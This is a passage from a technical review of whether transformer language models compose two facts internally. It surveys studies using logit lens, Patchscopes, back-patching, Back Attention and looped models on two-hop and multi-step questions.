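| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
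| 3 | 100 | 83 | 35 | – | – |
| 4 | 100 | 33 | 8 | 12 | – |
| 5 | 92 | 20 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Random guessing would be right about 4% of the time, so the model was essentially unable to solve five-step problems with two or more subtracted variables. About a third of the five-step problems have no subtracted variables, and these account for roughly two-thirds of its overall accuracy.

Lin, Xie and colleagues explain this with a shortcut. If no variable is subtracted, the model can ignore the variables and add up the numbers, keeping the signs in front of them. The first example becomes 6+2−3+4, which gives the right answer, 9, without the values of a or b. If the second step is b=3−a instead, the signs of the 6 and the 2 have to change, and the shortcut fails. The order of the steps doesn't affect a sum like this, which fits the finding that accuracy hardly depended on their order in the test problem.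 The model trained on a fixed order did almost as well with subtracted variables as without them, so these problems aren't too hard for a network of this size.

This is a broader kind of shortcut than the one about the Eiffel Tower. The model uses every number in the problem, and its method is valid for some cases, but it skips the intermediate result. This exact trick has no obvious counterpart in two-hop questions about facts, because you can't find the wife of Alice's son by adding the two relations.

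The model trained on a fixed order also relied on a regularity. Each variable always came from the previous step, so the model never had to work out which earlier step to use. Lin, Xie and colleagues therefore call its success a kind of shortcut too. But the model did compute and use the intermediate results, so a model can reason in steps and still depend on a surface pattern to find the results it needs.

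They also tested four language models from 2024 on three-step problems without letting them write out their reasoning. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% with no subtracted variables to about 30% with two, regardless of the order of the steps. It did better on nine-step problems with no subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two. A method that worked through every step would be unlikely to produce that pattern. However, this evidence is only behavioural and is of little use for judging today's models.

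### What each explanation predicts

The tests differ in which explanations they can rule out. In the table, "reuse" means that a single stored fact serves both hops, and the co-occurrence in the last row is between the head entity and the answer.

| Test | Memorised answers | Shortcuts | Two steps, duplicated storage | Two steps, reuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unseen II queries | Fail | Fail if facts are random, may pass if they are real | Pass | Pass |
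| OO queries | Fail | Fail if facts are random, may pass if they are real | Fail | Pass if the bridge entity's state has a suitable form |
| Decoding the bridge entity | Possible | Possible | Likely | Likely |
| Swapping it for another entity | Answer doesn't follow the new entity | Answer doesn't follow the new entity | Answer follows the new entity | Answer follows the new entity |
| Swapping it for the same entity from another context | No change if the model ignores the state | No change if the model ignores the state | No change if the states are interchangeable | No change if the states are interchangeable |
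| Removing co-occurrence | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | Little change | Little change |

A model can't have memorised the answers to unseen II queries, so correct answers to them show its shift away from memorisation during grokking. Correct answers rule out shortcuts only where the facts are random.

Swapping in a different entity's representation distinguishes the two explanations that need a bridge entity from the two that don't, whether the facts are random or real, but it can't distinguish duplicated storage from reuse. Swapping in another representation of the same entity doesn't distinguish any of the four explanations on its own, but it tests context invariance once a different-entity swap has succeeded.

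Only the OO test separates duplicated storage from reuse, and success on it is more informative than failure. A looped model can fail even though it stores facts only once, because its state for the bridge entity may have the wrong form. Zhang and Chen add that a looped model can succeed when trained on many more two-hop facts per atomic fact than the two or four they used, so failure may also reflect too little two-hop training. Success isn't conclusive either if the upper layers already hold copies of the O facts, as they did after Zhang and colleagues' extra training.

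Removing training text in which the first entity and the answer appear together distinguishes between the same explanations as swapping in another entity, but doesn't require finding the right hidden state. It also affects memorised answers, because a text that states the two-hop answer contains both names. It doesn't affect guesses based on the relation alone, so an evaluation has to exclude those separately. Few researchers can retrain a large model on filtered text, so SOCRATES filters the questions instead. Yang, Sun and colleagues added co-occurrence rather than removing it.

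Real models may also use more than one method for the same question. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* cites 2025 work by Lindsey and colleagues that found both true two-hop circuits and shortcut circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The answer might stay the same after a swap because the shortcut is enough to produce it, even though the model also computes the bridge entity.

### Why decoding the bridge entity settles so little

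Ye and colleagues note that earlier studies used logit lens results as evidence for intermediate entities. Such evidence is consistent with every column of the table. In their own experiments, the bridge entity was sometimes decodable when the model couldn't compose, and sometimes not decodable when it could. In ordinary text, Peru may be decodable after a mention of Machu Picchu simply because the model has learned to associate the two. Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which the upper layers of pretrained models often didn't use a correctly retrieved bridge entity.

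Decoding can still help predict success. Yang, Kassner and colleagues found that models represented the bridge entity more often in query types with higher composability. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) reports a similar link in pretrained models after some of their facts were edited. Suppose an edit changes Alice's son from Bob to Evan. The paper compared the edited model's hidden state at the bridge position with the original model's states for the old and new entities, across the layers where the second hop reads that state.

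With three of the editing methods, the models answered 36% to 45% of two-hop questions correctly when the state was closer to the new entity in most of those layers, and 14% to 24% when it was not. Across methods, how often the state matched the new entity correlated with how often the model composed the edited fact, with coefficients between 0.84 and 0.95 in the three models.

This measure is stricter than the logit lens because it tests whether the state resembles the representation the model uses for that entity. Even so, the model failed on more than half of the questions with a matching state and succeeded on some without one.

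Edits could also help distinguish duplicated storage from reuse in pretrained models, where nobody can construct an OO test for facts the model has already learned. Yang, Kassner and colleagues point out that if a model stores complex facts redundantly, an edit to a single-hop fact won't carry over to the multi-hop questions that depend on it. If an edit to the second-hop fact changes the model's answer about Bob's wife but not its answer about the wife of Alice's son, the model may hold a second copy that the edit missed. The bridge entity's state would first have to pass a swap test, because a state that can't trigger the edited lookup would produce the same result.

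## What pretrained language models do

In small transformers, the lower layers form the bridge entity, and the upper layers then do the second lookup if training has prepared them for it. Pretrained language models follow a similar order. Their second-hop failures are harder to explain, because nobody knows which facts their upper layers hold or which combinations of facts appeared in their training text.

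### Early evidence for each hop

*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya et al., 2024) tests the two hops separately in three Llama 2 models. Its dataset, TwoHopFact, has 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

The first-hop test used the logit lens to check whether this prompt gave the first token of Stevie Wonder's name a higher probability than a prompt about a different song or a different relation did. When the song changed, the original prompt gave the higher probability at the best layer in 71% of cases for the 7-billion-parameter model and 78% for the 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 50% expected by chance.

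For the second hop, they nudged the hidden state in the direction that most increases this probability and checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to those it makes for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The predictions moved closer in 64%, 65% and 61% of cases, from the smallest model to the largest. The evidence for the first hop was therefore stronger, and only the first hop improved with size.

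In the smallest model, both tests succeeded together in at most 46% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. But 46% is about the product of the tests' separate success rates, 71% and 64%, so success on one hop hardly predicted success on the other. If the model often chained the hops, the successes should coincide more. The second-hop test may be too coarse to show this, because it records only the direction of a small effect, not its size.

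### Sending a late state back to an early layer

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the depth at which each hop happens in six pretrained models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. A typical prompt is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the first hop gives John Lennon and the second gives Yoko Ono. They removed questions that a model could still answer when either the song or the word "performer" was left out. They then compared questions the model answered correctly with questions it got wrong even though it answered each hop correctly on its own.

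The experiments used Patchscopes, which decodes a hidden state by inserting it into a second prompt designed to make the model describe an entity. At "Imagine", the description named the bridge entity in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it had answered correctly. When the 40-layer Llama 2 13B answered correctly, the bridge entity first appeared at "Imagine" around layer 8 on average, and the answer first appeared at the final position around layer 17. In all six models, the bridge entity appeared at an earlier layer than the answer.

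This resembles the two-step circuit in small models, but the second lookup could instead begin at "Imagine". Both relations come before that word, so the state there can already depend on "spouse". In three of the six models, the answer became decodable at the final position before the bridge entity did, on average. This is only a hint that the final position sometimes receives an answer found elsewhere, because the averages cover different questions.

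Biran and colleagues suspected that the second hop fails when the bridge entity appears too late, after the layers that store the second fact. The timing partly supports this. In four of the six models, the bridge entity appeared later on failed questions than on successful ones, most clearly in Llama 3 8B (layer 12 versus layer 9). In the other two, it appeared slightly earlier.

They tested the idea with back-patching:

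1. Run the prompt and save the hidden state at one position after some layer.
2. Run the same prompt again, but at an earlier layer, overwrite the state at that position with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers finish and check the answer.

Back-patching gives one position a second pass through some of the layers, as a loop would, although the model was never trained with loops. Biran and colleagues tried many pairs of layers and counted a failure as repaired if any pair produced the right answer. The table gives the percentage of failures repaired by patching at "Imagine" or at the final position. The last column shows how often Patchscopes could decode the right answer at the final position on failed questions without back-patching.

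| Model | Repaired at "Imagine" | Repaired at final position | Right answer already decodable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 41 | 42 | 47 |
| Llama 2 13B | 32 | 36 | 33 |
| Llama 3 8B | 39 | 47 | 40 |
| Llama 3 70B | 57 | 58 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 66 | 56 | 65 |
| Pythia 12B | 63 | 62 | 52 |

### Early input or just more depth?

The repair rates are hard to interpret because each question gets so many attempts. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer. If each pair had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the right answer, the chance that at least one would succeed is

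$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{496} \approx 0.39$$

That is the rate for Llama 3 8B at "Imagine". Neighbouring pairs are not independent, which lowers the true figure. But the right answer is probably already among the model's top candidates, so a disturbance could move it into first place fairly often. A stricter test would choose one pair of layers using half of the questions and test it on the other half.

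If many of the repairs are genuine, they could have two causes, both of which Biran and colleagues mention. Early layers may be able to use the late state as input, which would give the model access to facts that only those layers store. Or the model may have needed more layers to finish its computation.

More depth seems to be the better explanation for why patches at "Imagine" work. In Llama 2 13B, the saved states that worked came mostly from the lower layers, where the model is still resolving the first hop. Moving one of these states back to a slightly earlier layer gives the model more layers in which to identify John Lennon.

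At the final position, the patches that worked in the same model tended to move a state from upper layers to lower ones. This is better evidence of compatibility, since a vector in an unfamiliar format would probably disrupt the early layers. But the right answer could already be decoded at that position about as often as back-patching repaired the failure. If the two sets of questions largely overlap, back-patching may often strengthen an answer the model has already computed. However, Patchscopes decodes a state by running it through further layers, which might complete an unfinished lookup.

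Back-patching also can't show that the early layers treat the inserted state as a representation of John Lennon, because the state always comes from the same prompt. To test that, a researcher could take a late state from a prompt about a song by another performer and insert it at the early layer. If the answer changed to that performer's spouse, the early layers would be using the late state as a representation of the performer, which would be good evidence of cross-layer alignment.

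### Letting lower layers read higher ones

*Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) studies prompts such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is". As in the standard test bed, the state at the first relation ("mother") can't depend on the second ("spouse"). The paper compares how Llama 2 7B ranked three candidates on 568 questions in which all three entities are people. The model ranked the right answer first in 52% of cases, the bridge entity (Mozart's mother) in 42%, and the answer to the second relation applied directly to the first person (Mozart's own spouse) in 5%.

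Their explanation starts from how the model looks up a single fact. The lower layers, roughly 7 to 20, add information about the entity. The deeper layers, roughly 20 to 31, combine this information with the relation to select an answer. In the failed two-hop questions, the final position reads the bridge entity from the first relation's position only at about layer 28. The last few layers can still use the bridge entity to raise the right answer's score, but they raise the bridge entity's own score more.

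On this account, the bridge entity's representation reaches the upper layers without the information that the lower layers would have added if its name had been in the prompt. The model can therefore fail even if the upper layers store the second fact. This resembles the mismatch between output and input that limits the small models. It also explains why the bridge entity is such a common wrong answer.

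Yu and colleagues then added a mechanism that lets a lower layer read the states of higher layers. The model first runs a complete forward pass and keeps all its hidden states. It then computes

$$B = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{h_s W_Q\,(h_t W_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d'}}\right) h_t W_V W_O$$

Here $h_s$ holds the states at the lower layer, $h_t$ holds the states from the higher layers, $d'$ is the width of the queries and keys, and the $W$ matrices are new parameters learned by fine-tuning. The model adds $B$ to the lower layer's input and repeats the forward pass from there. The table gives percentage accuracy on two-hop questions from Biran and colleagues' dataset, with Back Attention at layer 6.

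| Model | Original | With Back Attention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.5 | 47.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.8 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.5 | 37.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.8 | 40.1 |

These gains are large, but the original models had no fine-tuning on the task, so some of the improvement may come from learning the question format or from training questions that happened to reveal two-hop answers. An arithmetic experiment suggests that the location of Back Attention matters too. In the first Llama 7B model, adding it at layer 6 raised accuracy on sums of three numbers from 67% to 93%, and the gain shrank steadily at higher layers. A lower location also leaves more layers above it, so this could again be an effect of depth.

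In the learned attention for the Mozart question, the final position at layer 6 attends mainly to the states at "mother" from layers 27 to 30, as the explanation requires. This is a single example, but it shows that the mechanism can carry the bridge entity from late layers back to early ones.

Back Attention provides weaker evidence than back-patching about whether a late state is already in a format the lower layer can use, because its learned matrices can translate the state before it enters that layer, whereas back-patching inserts it unchanged. The gains from Back Attention suggest that late states contain the information needed for the second hop and that a fairly simple transformation can make it usable. Comparing Back Attention with a version that copies the same states without transforming them would show how much the translation contributes.

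Yu and colleagues also trained tiny models from scratch to add two or three numbers. A one-layer transformer reached 84% and a two-layer transformer 93%. A one-layer transformer with Back Attention reached 94% with 57% as many parameters as the two-layer model. So a second pass through one layer can replace a second layer on this task, much as it does in looped models.

### Invented facts and familiar bridge entities

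*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* tested whether models could combine two invented facts learned from separate documents. All four models in the main experiment, including GPT-4o, scored at chance on the held-out questions when they had to answer directly, but they did well on the same questions when they wrote out the steps. For Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the researchers could also measure the error on the correct answers, which was nearly identical to the error on answers shuffled between questions. These two models therefore showed no sign of partial learning that the accuracy figures might have hidden.

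Results from the small models predict this failure. The held-out questions are OO queries, and the person who links the two facts in each question never serves as a bridge entity in training, as in the second world of *DiscoLoop*.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* describes an attempt to train the missing bridge state directly. In the question "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", the model should identify Russ's spouse, Hay, by the time it has read "spouse". The researchers added a term to the training objective that applied to the state at this position after layer 10 of 32. One version rewarded the state for decoding to "Hay" through the output layer, and another rewarded it for pointing in the same direction as the embedding of "Hay".

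Two-hop accuracy didn't improve, but the experiment can't show whether aligned states would have helped, because the model never produced them on the held-out questions. The extra term fell to its target on the training questions, while on the held-out questions the cosine similarity with the right embedding stayed around 0.2, close to chance. The model had apparently learned each training question's bridge entity separately.

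The format of the facts may explain why the bridge state didn't generalise. The model learned whom Russ married from questions such as "Who is Russ married to?", where the answer comes after the question. Nothing in that training teaches the model to represent Hay at the word "spouse" inside a longer question. Johnston and colleagues' small models had the same problem with their templates.

The models did better when the two facts shared a training document. Placing other details about the couple between the two facts made little difference, but adding facts about three other chains lowered accuracy, and adding facts about ten lowered it to chance. Even then, the error on correct answers stayed slightly better than random. This fits a shortcut from the first person to the city, which more competing names would weaken.

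The researchers say they can't explain why a model can sometimes combine an invented fact with a natural one, as in the questions about a fictional person's favourite programming language. If pretraining and fine-tuning created different kinds of representation, a model shouldn't be able to combine one of each. Preliminary tests ruled out differences in the learning rate, the number of training passes and the use of paraphrases as the main cause.

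A possible answer comes from the small models, because these questions resemble OI queries. The invented fact always comes first, and the second fact is about a real entity such as Scala. Ordinary text mentions Scala in many contexts, both as the answer to a question and as the subject of other facts. The model may therefore already represent Scala with a fairly consistent state, and its upper layers may already be able to look up facts from that state. If so, fine-tuning only has to connect the fictional person to it. Hay, by contrast, is the answer in one fact and the subject of one other, and his name is a common word with an unrelated meaning.

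If this is right, the order of the facts should matter. The paper concludes that models can compose two facts as long as one is natural, but all 17 datasets put the invented fact first. A query with a natural first hop and an invented fact about Scala as the second hop would resemble an IO query, which ordinary small transformers fail. A pretrained model might still succeed if fine-tuning stores the new fact at several depths.

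One problem for this explanation is that Johnston and colleagues' models could use a fact in the first hop only if it had appeared there in a two-hop training question, and the fictional people's preferences never did. Familiarity with the bridge entity may make up for this, since their small models had no bridge entity as familiar as Scala. A researcher could test that by inventing both facts but using a real, well-known entity as the bridge, which would separate knowing the entity from having practised the particular second-hop fact.

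### Correct answers with no visible bridge entity

When both facts are natural, a model may answer correctly without using the bridge entity. Khandelwal and Pavlick measured how visible the intermediate result was on each question as one divided by its best logit lens rank at any layer. An intermediate result that reached the top scored 1, and one that never rose above tenth place scored at most 0.1.

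For 82% of the examples that Llama 3 3B answered correctly, the score was either below 0.1 or at least 0.5, so the intermediate result was usually either prominent or almost absent. Its trace could also differ between tasks with the same structure, such as adding 10 to a number and then doubling it, and adding 100 and then doubling it.

Across tasks, the visibility of the intermediate result was only weakly related to accuracy ($r^2 = 0.22$). Khandelwal and Pavlick conclude that models use both routes effectively. Representation reuse would therefore explain only some of a pretrained model's correct answers, even with a full account of how the bridge entity feeds the second lookup.

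As in the small models, the absence of a trace doesn't prove that the model took a direct route. This especially concerns names, which often take several tokens, while many antonyms take one. Khandelwal and Pavlick report that intervening on the hidden states also supports their distinction.

The direct route is most plausible where the subject already suggests the answer. The correlation between a weak trace and a single shift from subject to answer also held in four other models, with an average $r^2$ of 0.66. In the task about directors' birth years, however, the shift has to predict only the first token of the answer, which may give only the decade, as when Llama 3 splits "1942" into "194" and "2". A film's period is a good clue to the decade in which its director was born, so the shift could fit well even if it could not predict the exact year.

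### Do longer chains use more layers?

If a model works through a chain one step at a time, longer chains should need more layers. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* with short family stories. A two-hop story might say that Michael has a son called John and that John has a sister called Elizabeth. The model must then complete the sentence "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". They tested pretrained models with up to 14 billion parameters on stories with 2 to 10 hops.

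The prompt contains all the facts about the people, so the model doesn't have to retrieve them from its weights. But it needs rules such as "a son's sister is a daughter", and it may need them at several depths. With 14 possible relations, there are at most 196 pairs to combine, so storing the rules more than once would take little capacity compared with storing thousands of facts twice. Success on this task is therefore weak evidence about whether a model can reuse a single stored fact.

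In several of the larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the right answer became decodable a few layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference and had poor accuracy at every length. Activation patching gave the more general result that, in longer stories, information about a relation began to spread to later positions at an earlier layer, so the models used more of their depth to combine the relations.

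This partly conflicts with earlier work by Csordás and colleagues, who found no evidence that models use their later layers to combine intermediate results in multi-hop questions. Curth and colleagues think their task made the effect easier to detect because it controlled the number of hops and required only a one-token answer. They describe their evidence for pretrained models as limited.

The pattern was clearer in GPT-2 and Pythia models fine-tuned on 1,000 stories. Models with all their parameters updated found the answers to short chains in earlier layers and used most of their depth to combine relations in long ones. But these models did worse on stories of 11 to 15 hops, which were longer than those in their training. Models with small updates to only their attention layers kept their accuracy on the longer stories, although their answers became decodable at about the same depth for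 every length.

Curth and colleagues suggest that the fully fine-tuned models had no layers left for longer chains. An ordinary transformer that gives each step its own layers would naturally have this limit, but a looped model can avoid it by running more passes. The other models' success is harder to interpret because the longer stories contain more brothers and sisters. An extra sibling usually doesn't change the answer, so a model could do well without following every step.

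### Looped models and larger models

A pretrained looped model would be the best place to test representation reuse on natural facts, because it applies the same stored facts on every pass. The main question would be whether its states for bridge entities have the right form, which the available evidence doesn't answer directly. Zhang and colleagues' looped models were trained on facts from Wikidata5M but not on ordinary text, and Fu and colleagues tested their pretrained models only on general benchmarks. The example from Ouro-1.4B doesn't show whether the model failed to use the intermediate result because of its form.

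None of this work compares a pretrained looped model's state for "the performer of Imagine" after one pass with its state for the name "John Lennon", or swaps one for the other. It is therefore unclear whether ordinary pretraining creates cross-layer alignment in these models. Zhang and Chen's results give some reason for doubt, since training on every word often damaged the second hop in their small looped models.

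For the largest ordinary models, the evidence comes mainly from their answers. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* compares 19 models, the newest from the first half of 2025, on samples of 1,500 questions from Biran and colleagues' dataset. It counts only questions where the model knew both single facts, and excludes those the model could answer with the first entity or the first relation missing. Many models scored zero in most question categories when they had to answer immediately, but most had some success in at least half of them when they wrote out their reasoning. The gap may be shrinking as models grow, but these exclusions can't remove answers memorised from the training text.

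Khandelwal and Pavlick's results give less reason to expect larger models to do better because of size alone. On four tasks without that filter, Llama 3 failed to combine some of the pairs of facts it knew, and its failure rate was no lower with 405 billion parameters than with 70 billion. The failure rate was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, and 41% for DeepSeek-V3 and 31% for DeepSeek-R1. o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 could write up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning before answering, so their lower rates don't show that they combine facts more reliably in a single forward pass.

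These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores shouldn't be taken as estimates for today's frontier models. A comparable test of newer models would have to prevent them from reasoning in writing before they answer. The 2025 comparison left out reasoning models because the researchers couldn't always prevent this.
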